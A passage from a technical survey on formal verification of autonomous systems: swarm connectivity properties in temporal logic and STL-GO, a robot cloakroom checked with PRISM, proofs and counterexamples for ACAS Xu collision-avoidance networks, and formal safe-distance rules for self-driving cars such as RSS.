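With three robots, any division separates one robot from the other two, so the swarm cannot split two against two. But suppose robot 2 shuttles between robots 1 and 3, which never meet. Each robot is in contact again and again, so Dixon and colleagues' property holds, but all three are never in contact at once. This swarm therefore violates the stronger version that Winfield and colleagues had written, G F (*every robot is connected*). The two formulas look almost the same, and they are equivalent for two robots.

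G F *together* also has no deadline, so an engineer would probably want G F[0,60] *together*, which limits each separation to a minute.

The model can also affect the result. On a grid that wraps round, the pairs driving north and south would meet again on the far side, and the model checker could count this as a reunion. Dixon and colleagues guarded against such effects in their own counterexamples by proving that a synchronous failure which would also occur on an infinite grid can be extended to every larger grid.

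### Counting neighbours in STL-GO

A swarm of *n* robots can be divided into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, or about 550 billion for 40 robots, so listing every division soon becomes impractical. *STL-GO* allows a shorter specification because its operators can count an agent's neighbours and place conditions on them.

The agents are the points of a graph, and each link has a direction and a weight, such as a distance. The operator In counts an agent's incoming links whose weight lies in a chosen range and whose sender satisfies a chosen formula. It holds if the count lies in a second chosen range. Out does the same for outgoing links. Both can refer to several graphs, so a formula can require that a drone can sense another drone, communicate with it, or both.

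Writing In≥1 *p* for "at least one neighbour satisfies *p*", the alpha property becomes G F In≥1 *true* for each robot. To describe the whole group, let *home* be true only of robot 1, and define

*near₀* = *home*

*nearₖ* = *home* ∨ In≥1 *nearₖ₋₁*

Then *nearₖ* means that a robot can reach robot 1 in at most *k* radio hops. Four robots are in one piece exactly when all of them satisfy *near₃*. With FA for "all agents", the group property is

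G F FA *near₃*

For 40 robots, the formula needs 39 levels instead of 550 billion divisions. The order of the operators matters because FA G F *near₃* would let each robot rejoin robot 1 at a different time.

This formula is too strict for a swarm that should tolerate breakdowns, because it fails forever if one robot's radio dies. The 2025 paper also uses graphs of shortest distances, which record how far apart agents are along chains of links. An engineer could use such a graph to require instead that at least one robot can reach 35 of the other 39. This formula is very short because the program that builds the graph has already worked out which robots can reach each other. That program therefore becomes part of the specification and needs checking as well.

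The paper's drone simulations show how much individual and group results can differ. The researchers checked 81 time windows for a separation of at least 0.3 miles.

| Drones | Windows in which one chosen drone kept its distance | Windows in which all drones did |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 76 | 76 |
| 10 | 74 | 64 |
| 50 | 59 | 0 |
| 500 | 65 | 0 |

With 50 drones, at least one pair was too close in every window, but an operator who watched only the chosen drone would have seen no problem in most of them. The group check is still fast, taking about 86 milliseconds with 500 drones, compared with 0.17 milliseconds for the single-drone check.

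The researchers also designed a monitor that runs on each agent, uses only the data available there, and can answer "unknown". In a test on a bicycle-sharing network, the monitor at a station with data from nearby stations could not decide one of two properties on 19 of 31 days. The monitor assumes that every agent has the complete graph of links. That may be fine for bicycle stations, but a robot with this graph can already determine whether the swarm has split. If the links change, the agents have to send each other updates, which a robot cut off from the swarm can't receive.

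*Multi-Agent Planning with Spatio-Temporal and Topological Constraints using STL-GO* (Paul, Kudalkar and colleagues, 2026) uses the logic to generate plans instead of monitoring them. In its search-and-rescue example, locator drones find emergencies and assign rescuers to them. With nine locators and three rescuers, the faster of its methods found plans in 16.5 seconds when the specification included sensing, communication and task graphs, and in under 2 seconds without graph operators. The paper proves that any plan the method finds satisfies the formula. The proof assumes a central planner that knows exactly how the drones and their surroundings behave, and it covers a limited time.

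One of their formulas has a gap similar to the one in the alpha property. The requirement is that once a locator detects an emergency, the information must reach another locator or a rescuer within a set time. The formula only requires that some locator has a communication link to another drone within that time. If locator A detects a fire while out of communication range, and locators B and C are in contact on the other side of the map, the formula holds even though A has not passed on the information. Naming the locator that detected the emergency would help, but the formula would also have to include the message to express the whole requirement.

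### From a few agents to any number

Adding a fourth alpha robot on the 5 × 5 grid multiplies the number of states by 200, to 1.6 billion. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) reduce the number by recording the robots' positions relative to a reference instead of to the grid, since a swarm behaves the same way wherever it is. On this grid, ignoring the swarm's overall position cuts the number of states by at most a factor of 25, which doesn't offset the 200-fold increase from one more robot. Better encodings alone therefore won't extend verification from 3 robots to 40.

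Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for every number of agents at once. No algorithm can do this for all systems, but some systems have a cutoff, a number *c* such that if the property holds for up to *c* agents, it holds for any number.

A variation on the delivery drones shows how a cutoff can arise. Suppose any number of identical drones share one crossing, move one at a time, and may enter only when the crossing is empty. If some run leads to a crash, with two drones in the crossing together, those two can make the same moves with all the other drones deleted, because removing a drone can't make an empty crossing occupied. They would then crash on their own. So if two drones can't crash, no larger number can, and the cutoff is 2.

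The argument works because the drones are identical, a crash involves only two of them, and removing one drone never prevents another from moving as before. The alpha algorithm does not meet the third condition. If robot 1 is removed from the failing run, robot 2 turns back to look for its neighbour instead of driving on, so the proof for two robots does not extend to three.

The failure, however, does extend to larger swarms. If any number of robots in a row drive north and one more at the end of the row drives south, the last robot gets lost exactly as robot 3 did. With α at 1 and a radio range of one square, the synchronous model therefore fails for every swarm of three or more, provided the grid is wide enough for the row.

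Checking only a small swarm can also make a working algorithm appear to fail. Dixon and colleagues mention a related algorithm that moves a swarm towards a light and typically needs at least five robots, so a check with three would wrongly suggest that it doesn't work.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, check swarms of any size using a single abstract model, which may be much smaller than the swarm. Counter abstraction records how many robots are in each state. If it stops counting at some number, for example by distinguishing only "none", "one" and "more than one", the model stays finite however many robots there are. They tested the technique on the alpha algorithm. Their *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, also from 2015, gives a procedure that always decides correctly whether a swarm fitting their formal model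 has a given emergent property, and applies it to the beta algorithm.

The parameters in "parametric" verification can be timing settings rather than the number of agents. Schultz and Balachandran (2021), in *Formal Specification and Parametric Verification of the ICAROUS Distributed Merging Protocol*, studied a NASA protocol that lets pilotless aircraft agree on when each will pass through an intersection. The aircraft elect a leader, which sends out regular messages so that they all work from the same arrival times. Schultz and Balachandran checked 1,836 combinations of two timing settings in under six minutes, always with three aircraft and over a limited period.

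From the results they derived a rule for avoiding collisions. *H* is the interval between the leader's messages, *L* is how long an aircraft waits before it calls an election, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the distances and speeds they used, the rule is

2*H* + ⌊1000/*L*⌋ × *L* ≤ 2000

The leader needs time for two rounds of messages before the aircraft reach the last zone, and every extra election delays the first round. A small change in *L* can therefore have a large effect on the maximum *H*. If *L* is 500, two elections fit into the available time and *H* can be at most 500, but if *L* is 520, only one fits and the maximum rises to 740. Schultz and Balachandran describe the method as approximate and suggest using it before attempting a full proof.

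The result for three aircraft can't hold for every number of aircraft, because the intersection has limited capacity. If all the aircraft must pass within the same 100 seconds and each needs 10 seconds to itself, at most ten can pass. A general proof would need an assumption about how many aircraft arrive.

The presentation also states the scheduling requirement for each aircraft separately. Each aircraft's arrival time must lie between its earliest possible time and its latest possible time minus a separation time *P*. Two aircraft with the same limits can satisfy this with identical arrival times, because the requirement omits the condition that any two arrival times differ by at least *P*. The property the researchers checked does compare pairs of aircraft, but it only forbids two from being due to leave the last zone at exactly the same moment, so a gap of one time unit passes.

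### A cloakroom run by robots

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested a swarm that stores and retrieves coats at public events. They took their requirements from an earlier application of AERoS, a six-stage process for arguing that a swarm's emergent behaviour is safe. AERoS is based on guidance for machine-learning systems, and engineers who follow it specify how the swarm as a whole should behave rather than what each robot does.

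For a cloakroom open to the public, the main hazards are collisions and blocked escape routes. The researchers worked with these requirements:

- **Red zone:** No robot may ever enter the area in front of the fire exit, which is large enough to cover a doorway.
- **Amber zone:** No more than one robot at a time may enter the 50-centimetre strip around the red zone.
- **Density:** Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than 10 seconds.

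The red-zone requirement applies to individual robots, since the swarm meets it whenever every robot does. The other two depend on what several robots do at once. The effect of the density limit also depends on the size of the swarm. In a swarm of 50, it allows four stationary robots wherever they stand, so all four could be blocking the same aisle. The researchers' swarm had only five robots, so the limit allows none to be stationary, because even one would be 20% of the swarm.

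They studied the swarm in four ways. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and 10 in a detailed one that included physics and sensor noise. They used the data to build models for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Finally, they ran five trials with real robots in an arena 3.7 metres square. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

A typical PRISM query was

P=? [F≤T *red*]

which asks for the probability that a robot enters the red zone within time *T*. It calculates a number but sets no limit. The requirement itself allows no entry at all, which is AG ¬*red*, and PRISM found a violation after 11 time steps in the model based on the simple simulator. The amber zone is less clear. The researchers also say that robots should spend "minimal time" there, without giving a figure that a probability or duration could be compared with. (Probabilistic FRETISH could express such a limit,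 but somebody would first have to choose it.)

The simulations and the real robots all violated the fire-exit requirement, but by very different amounts. In the model based on the simple simulator, a robot was in the red zone during 14 of 200 one-second steps. The table compares the detailed simulator with the real robots.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
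| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The real robots obstructed the fire exit more than a third of the time and crowded the amber zone four times as long as in simulation. With a crowding limit of, say, 20 seconds, the swarm would have passed in simulation but failed with real robots.

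The exact figures may be unreliable, because there were only five real trials and the cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, for example under a coat carrier, and once for almost 23 seconds. The simulator's figures also conflict with the stated counting rule, under which a robot in the red zone also counts as being in the amber zone. The amber zone should then contain at least one robot for at least 46 seconds, but the two amber figures add up to only 42. Perhaps the researchers left out the red zone when they measured the amber times.

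The PRISM results add less independent evidence than a separate method would, because the models summarise the simulations and are almost guaranteed to agree with them. PRISM examines every run of a model, but these models contain only averages of what happened in the recorded trials. A violation found this way is worth taking seriously, but a pass would have been weak evidence that the robots never block the exit. By contrast, Dixon and colleagues' model covers every possible move, but only for two or three robots on a small grid.

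Building the models was still useful because the verification engineers noticed that the simple simulator had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one. PRISM also showed that the robots spent more time avoiding things than searching or carrying, which could leave them dodging each other without doing any work. The researchers plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

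The violations are unsurprising, because the robots wander at random and have no information about where the fire exit is. The proposed remedy is a radio beacon at the exit that robots steer away from. If it works for each robot, the whole swarm meets the red-zone requirement. For the amber zone, a robot that comes close would also need a way to detect whether another robot is already there.

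## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance: proved properties and unsafe encounters

Unlike the cloakroom robots, ACAS Xu has detailed information about what it must avoid. It tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and advises an unmanned aircraft, the ownship, how to turn away from it. This is meant to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

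ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as the final layer of protection, most active in the last minute before a possible collision. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. The designers of ACAS X instead assigned a large penalty to a near collision and a small one to each alert, and had a computer work out the best advice for each situation and store it in a table.

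The table for ACAS Xu takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. These networks are an early research prototype, so a fault in them is not necessarily a fault in the table or in the versions of ACAS X that regulators have since accepted.

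Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the ownship, and the two aircraft's speeds. The previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks to use. The network scores each of the five options, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The options are "clear of conflict", which means no action is necessary, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to either side.

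### Properties of one piece of advice

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each property requires the scores to meet a given condition for every input in a given range. The formulas need no temporal operators because each describes a single piece of advice.

Each network has 300 nodes that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. If it were fixed in advance which case applies to each node, checking a property would take only linear arithmetic, but the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations make the check hard. Reluplex starts by allowing node values that violate this rule, then corrects them one node at a time. It considers a node's two cases separately only after correcting that node five times. If it rules out every input that would violate the property, the property holds, apart from a small risk of error from rounding in the tool's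 arithmetic.

| Property | Input range | Required advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards the ownship; ownship at 980 feet per second or more, intruder at 960 or more | Anything except "clear of conflict" | holds on all 42 networks tested |
| 5 | Intruder 250 to 400 feet away, ahead and slightly to the left, flying the opposite way; both at 400 feet per second or less; vertical separation already lost | Strong right | holds on the one network tested |
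| 8 | Intruder behind and to the right, flying roughly the same way; both at 600 to 1,200 feet per second; 100 seconds until loss of vertical separation; previous advice "weak left" | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" | fails on the one network tested |

Under Property 3, if an intruder is coming straight at the ownship, the next piece of advice must be a turn. The property doesn't specify the direction or require the turn to help, and no turn could help if the aircraft are at the same height. They approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so even from 1,800 feet they come within 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 12 feet sideways.

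Property 5 requires the network to advise a hard turn away from an intruder on the left. It covers only situations where the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart and have lost vertical separation, so the near collision has already happened. The advice could still prevent an actual crash, but proving the property does not show whether the network prevents near collisions.

Property 8 requires that the network not suddenly advise a different turn when there is plenty of time. Reluplex found an input for which the network violates this property. The network's advice for that input also differed from the original table's, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

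Sometimes networks failed a property because the property itself was flawed. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower than the ownship. 35 of 36 networks violated it, but the researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead says that property 2 requires "clear of conflict" never to be the *best* advice. If the input range is unchanged, this version would count a network as unsafe for correctly advising "clear of conflict" when a slow aircraft is more than 9 nautical miles away.

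The ten properties are still a standard test. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 checks of them and allows 116 seconds for each. In 2017, checking property 1 took about 110 hours in total on 41 networks and timed out on the other four. The competition also checks property 3 on all 45 networks. Guy Katz and colleagues had left out the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may well be the right advice in those cases, but the competition's version of the property counts it as a violation.

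### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

People care about whether the two aircraft ever come too close. With *nmac* for "near mid-air collision", the property is

G ¬*nmac*

on every run that begins with the aircraft out of range of each other.

The ten properties don't imply this, partly because they cover only some of the possible inputs. But even a property that covered every input could still allow a collision. Suppose that whenever an intruder is ahead, a network alternates each second between advising "weak left" and "weak right". It never advises "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the output condition of property 3. Yet the ownship's heading never changes by more than 1.5 degrees, and it flies almost straight into the intruder.

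To check G ¬*nmac*, researchers have to combine the networks with a model of how the aircraft move, because each piece of advice changes the ownship's position and therefore the next input. This is called closed-loop verification. Checking a network by itself, as Reluplex does, is open-loop verification.

### Searching backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted a closed-loop proof for the prototype's full range of speeds and directions. Following every possible encounter forwards would waste effort on aircraft that never come close, so they started from the near collisions and worked backwards:

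1. They divided all possible near collisions into 1,267,200 groups, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advice, and whether the aircraft had been at the same height throughout.
2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the ownship was following that advice.
3. They rounded these earlier situations to points on a grid and ran the networks on them. If a network would have given different advice, they discarded the situation.
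4. They repeated this until no situations remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, which is where an encounter begins.

If no situations remain for any group, the version of the system with rounded inputs is safe. If the search reaches the start of an encounter, the researchers replay that encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the original system avoids the near collision, they make the grid finer and search again.

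They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that keeps a constant speed and follows advice exactly and immediately. They checked the distance between the two aircraft once a second.

The search usually found near collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred with the original networks. Bak and Tran describe four of these encounters in detail, including two from later searches over narrower speed ranges.

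| Ownship speed (feet per second) | Intruder speed (feet per second) | What happened | Final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The ownship turned as soon as the intruder came within range, but was too slow to get clear | 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | The ownship was already clear of the intruder's path and turned back into it | 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | The ownship kept turning right when it should probably have stopped | 499 feet |
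| 111 | 390 | The advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the near collision | under 500 feet |

The second encounter is the most worrying because the system caused the near collision. The published starting positions and speeds imply that the aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the system turned the ownship to the right for almost a minute.

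The fourth probably comes from how the networks receive the bearing, which is as a number from −180 to 180 degrees. When an intruder passes directly behind the ownship, this number jumps from one end of the range to the other although the intruder has barely moved. An open-loop property requiring the same advice at −180 and 180 degrees could have caught this, but none of the ten properties requires it in general.

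Since many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. Even the low end of that range, about 590 knots, is faster than an airliner normally cruises. With this restriction, they proved that the rounded version was safe. The proof took about 32 minutes and doesn't cover the original networks.

Random testing is a poor way to find these failures. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, the same number as in an early evaluation of the system. They found an average of 17 near collisions per batch when the aircraft were at the same height. When the aircraft started at different heights, as in the third encounter, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in every 14 batches.

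The model has no sensor noise or slow reactions, so these can't explain the failures. But the search doesn't measure how often such encounters would occur, and three of the four intruders were flying at about 650 knots or more.

No system can guarantee G ¬*nmac* against every intruder because, as Bak and Tran acknowledge, a faster aircraft that is trying to cause a collision can succeed. Designers therefore usually measure how much a system reduces near collisions on average. According to the 2025 review, TCAS reduces them by a factor of about 8 when one of the two aircraft has it. A system can do well by this measure and still cause near collisions like the one in the second encounter.

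A specification could also forbid advice that causes a near collision between aircraft that would have missed each other by flying straight on. A system that never advised a turn would satisfy this requirement, so the requirement could only supplement the average.

### Starting from a definition of safe advice

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) examines the version of ACAS X that tells pilots to climb or descend. It first works out geometrically when an advisory is safe, then checks the system's table rather than neural networks.

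Suppose the advice is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot must accelerate upwards at a quarter of *g* or more until the aircraft reaches that rate. The slowest climb that complies follows a curve and then a straight line, and every other permitted flight path lies above it. An intruder is therefore safe if, at every time *t*, it is far enough to the side of this slowest climb or far enough below it:

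|*r* − *ct*| > 500 or *h* − *s*(*t*) < −100

Here *r* is the initial horizontal distance in feet, *c* is the closing speed, *h* is the intruder's initial height above the ownship, and *s*(*t*) is the height gained in the slowest climb, measured relative to the intruder's steady climb or descent.

Using a theorem prover, Jeannin and colleagues proved that if every piece of advice meets this condition when issued, no near mid-air collision occurs. Although the condition applies to a single piece of advice, it accounts for the aircraft's future movement and so implies the whole-encounter requirement, which the Reluplex properties do not. Such a proof takes hundreds of hours of human labour, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022).

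They then compared the condition with the advice in the ACAS X table, which covers 648 billion situations. They first looked at the roughly 196 billion in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict". In about 15 billion of these, the table's advice violated the condition although other advice would have met it.

Many of these violations were harmless. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later, but the condition requires the first advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever. The researchers therefore proved a weaker condition, which allows later advice to correct the first. Across the whole table, between 32 million and 899 million situations violated the weaker condition, depending on how quickly and sharply the researchers assumed the pilot would react.

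In one situation that violated the first condition, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. An intruder 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher is descending towards it at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continue, the intruder passes about 560 feet below the ownship. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot levels off at once, the aircraft pass with only about 30 feet of vertical separation, unless later advice prevents it. So following the table's advice, too, could lead to a near collision. The ACAS X developers had found the same problem in simulation and were already fixing it.

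The comparison covers only the situations stored in the table, although the real system also interpolates between them. It assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that never changes its vertical speed. Some advice that violates the conditions is still safe, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the proofs to an intruder that makes its own decisions.

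Guy Katz and colleagues had suggested combining this approach with Reluplex. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, showed how to use such safe regions to check neural networks. If a network's advice always meets the condition, the proof of safety for unlimited time also applies to the network.

They tried this on networks that give vertical advice. For intruders in level flight, they proved two of eight cases safe, those where the previous advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend". In each of the other six, they found thousands of unsafe regions. In one example, the previous advice was to climb, the network reversed it to a strong descent, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The proofs exclude situations where the network advises "clear of conflict". Both safe cases failed once the intruder could climb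 or descend.

Teuber and colleagues describe a near collision as aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally *or* 100 feet vertically. Under that wording, two aircraft at the same height would count as a near collision however far apart they were. The formula the paper builds on is correct. It requires the aircraft to be far enough apart horizontally or vertically, so they violate it only when they are too close in both directions.

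### Closed-loop verification in 2026

The first closed-loop proofs for such networks needed narrow conditions. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) proved that networks inspired by ACAS X could be safe, but found potentially unsafe encounters when they loosened the limits on how the aircraft fly. Bak and Tran report that the proof for horizontal advice fixed the aircraft's speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second and took 227 hours of processor time. With their method, they proved a rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe at those speeds in about a minute.

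More recent work has focused on the general problem of verifying a neural network together with the machine it controls. Most methods search forwards, because backward searches have scaled poorly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) introduces better backward methods and combines them with forward ones. The combination performs much better than earlier tools on the paper's benchmarks. According to *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), the basic difficulty is that precise methods scale badly as the number of variables grows.

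Many closed-loop methods also cover only a limited time. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, defines the problem for a single network and a fixed number of steps, whereas ACAS Xu switches between 45 networks. The fourth encounter lasted 159 seconds, so a proof covering only the first two minutes would have missed the near collision.

Bak and Tran have shown that the original prototype isn't safe over its full range, so faster tools can't prove that it is. A proof would require changing the system. Bak and Tran suggest building the rounding into the aircraft's software, so that the aircraft uses the system they can verify. Julian and Kochenderfer propose modifying the networks' advice or making the system issue alerts more readily.

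The proofs are further from covering several aircraft that all take advice. Each ACAS Xu network considers only one intruder, and Jeannin and colleagues' model can't represent the special advice that ACAS X gives when there are several intruders. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) and *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) address larger groups.

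Bak and Tran's proof for a fast ownship assumes that the intruder flies straight, so it does not cover two aircraft that both use the prototype. An intruder with the same networks would turn as well, and the two could turn into each other's path even though each was following advice that would be safe against an aircraft flying straight. TCAS reduces this risk by having aircraft exchange messages about which way they will manoeuvre. A proof for two aircraft with ACAS Xu would have to include both sets of networks and any such messages. Its backward search would have to consider 25 combinations of previous advice at each step instead of five.

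## Driving rules: turning "endanger nobody" into a distance

Aircraft with TCAS exchange messages about how they will manoeuvre, but drivers mostly rely on traffic law to know what to expect from each other. Lawmakers wrote that law for people to interpret, so engineers who want an autonomous car to obey it need a more exact version.

In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues formalised part of the German law on overtaking in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. The law requires that when a driver moves into the left lane to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". It doesn't define who counts as following, what endangers them or how long the duty lasts.

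### What counts as endangering

Rizaldi and colleagues, who include legal scholars, took their answers from court rulings and legal commentaries. Their property is

G (*begin-overtaking* → *safe-distance-behind*)

The follower is the vehicle behind in the left lane. The overtaking driver may make it slow down, but must leave it enough room to stop safely even if the overtaking car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. This duty lasts from the moment the overtaking car touches the lane marking until it is completely in the left lane, which takes one second in the worked example.

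One second is short, but if the gap is large enough when the lane change ends, a follower that reacts in time can avoid a collision even if the car ahead then makes an emergency stop. Rizaldi and colleagues used the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that, in their model of two braking cars, their check accepts a gap exactly when no collision follows.

In the example, the overtaking car and the follower both start at 16.7 metres per second, about 20 metres apart. Both can brake equally hard and the follower reacts within a second, so it needs a gap of only 16.7 metres, the distance it covers in that second. The lane change passes because the actual gap is larger.

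The definition of overtaking is a weak point. The program counts a lane change as overtaking only if the car later returns to its original lane. Suppose a car pulls out in front of a faster one, which hits it from behind. The first car never returns to the right lane, so *begin-overtaking* is false throughout the recording and the property holds vacuously, even though it should prevent this kind of accident.

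The law also tells the driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi and colleagues wrote this as

G (*merging* ↔ *safe-to-return*)

where ↔ means "exactly when". Their example failed this property. As printed, almost any overtaking manoeuvre would fail, because *merging* is true only at the moment the car starts to return, while *safe-to-return* normally stays true afterwards. With → in place of ↔ the example passed, but that formula only forbids returning too early. A driver who stays in the left lane forever complies with it. A time limit, which they mention as an option, would be closer to the law.

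### Deriving a safe distance

A more ambitious proposal came from Mobileye, a company that develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It is their mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care not to harm others. They start from five informal rules:

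1. Never drive into the back of another vehicle.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Having priority is no excuse for hitting someone who fails to yield.
4. Take extra care when something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

They wanted a proof because road testing would take too long. They estimated that showing a car causes no more than one fatality per billion hours would require about 30 billion miles of driving, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again.

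The first rule concerns two cars in a single lane, neither of which reverses. In the worst case, the leader, travelling at speed *u*, brakes at *B*, the hardest braking the model allows. The follower, travelling at speed *v*, accelerates at its maximum rate *a* throughout its reaction time *ρ*, then brakes at *b*, the weakest braking it is permitted.

- During the reaction time, the follower covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*.
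- It then covers (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* before it stops.
- The leader covers *u*² / 2*B* before it stops.

The follower must start far enough back to make up the difference, so the safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

or zero if this is negative. The derivation assumes that *B* is greater than *b*. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so nobody needs to check the moments in between.

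Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during a 1-second reaction time, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 31.5 metres while reacting and 136.1 metres while braking. The leader covers 56.3 metres, so the safe distance is about 111 metres.

If the gap becomes smaller than this, RSS defines the situation as dangerous and prescribes a "proper response". For one reaction time, the follower may do anything except accelerate harder than *a*. It must then brake at *b* or more until the gap is safe again.

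### The same theorem with a different number

If the designers assume that the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s², its stopping distance rises to 75 metres and the safe distance falls to about 93. The theorem holds for both values of *B*, because it guarantees only that the follower won't hit a leader that brakes no harder than *B*.

Suppose a follower stays 93 metres behind the leader, and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² after all. If the follower does the worst that RSS permits, it hits the stationary leader at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h.

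The value of *B* also affects who is to blame, because RSS forbids the leader to brake harder than *B* in a dangerous situation. If a child runs into the road and the leader brakes at 8 m/s² when the limit is 6, the leader has broken the rules, not the follower that hits it. I doubt many courts would agree, so a limit chosen to keep traffic moving could produce a definition of blame that nobody wants.

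The table shows how much the distance can change with the assumptions when both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The 0.3-second figures come from an example in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), an introduction to the method for logicians and software researchers.

| Assumptions | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| The worked example | 111 m |
| Leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 93 m |
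| Leader could stop instantly | 168 m |
| Follower can be relied on to brake at 6 m/s² | 66 m |
| Reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² | 70 m |
| Rizaldi and colleagues: 1-second reaction, no acceleration, equal braking | 30 m |

Each row is a different specification of "do not hit someone from behind". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and say that regulators should set the values, since a driver can't know how hard the car in front can brake. A very high value for *B* makes the assumption safer but the driving extremely defensive. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the boundary in RSS between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts.

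Standards bodies have taken up the question. Hasuo singles out the work on IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard for the assumptions in models of automated vehicle behaviour.

### If every vehicle complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the distance rule to sideways movement, junctions, pedestrians and hidden traffic, and prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow the resulting rules. Two cars can collide only after they have become too close both lengthways and sideways. As soon as they are too close in both directions, the rules require the proper response, which prevents the collision.

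The proof covers one pair of cars at a time. A car with several neighbours works out the limit that each one places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. This works because the limits never conflict. If RSS also required a leader to speed up when another car approached fast from behind, the leader might have to accelerate and brake at once, and the proof would have to cover all the cars together.

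Pairwise checks failed for the three delivery drones because the drones had to make deliveries as well as avoid collisions. The RSS theorem guarantees only that no cars crash, a requirement they could meet by staying parked.

Hasuo describes the arrangement as a set of contracts in which each car may assume that the others behave responsibly, and its designers must show that it also behaves responsibly. Hasuo also notes that the existing proofs were done on paper and could contain human errors. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) addresses this for cars driving one behind another, using the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that RSS prevents collisions. It also translates the model into Python code for simulation. If testing code translated from an unverified model reveals a counterexample, that counterexample also applies to the model.

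### If one does not comply

If a car on a busy motorway is surrounded and the other cars all close in, nothing it does can prevent a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the only way to rule this out is to stay in the car park. They therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, which is a weaker goal than never being in one.

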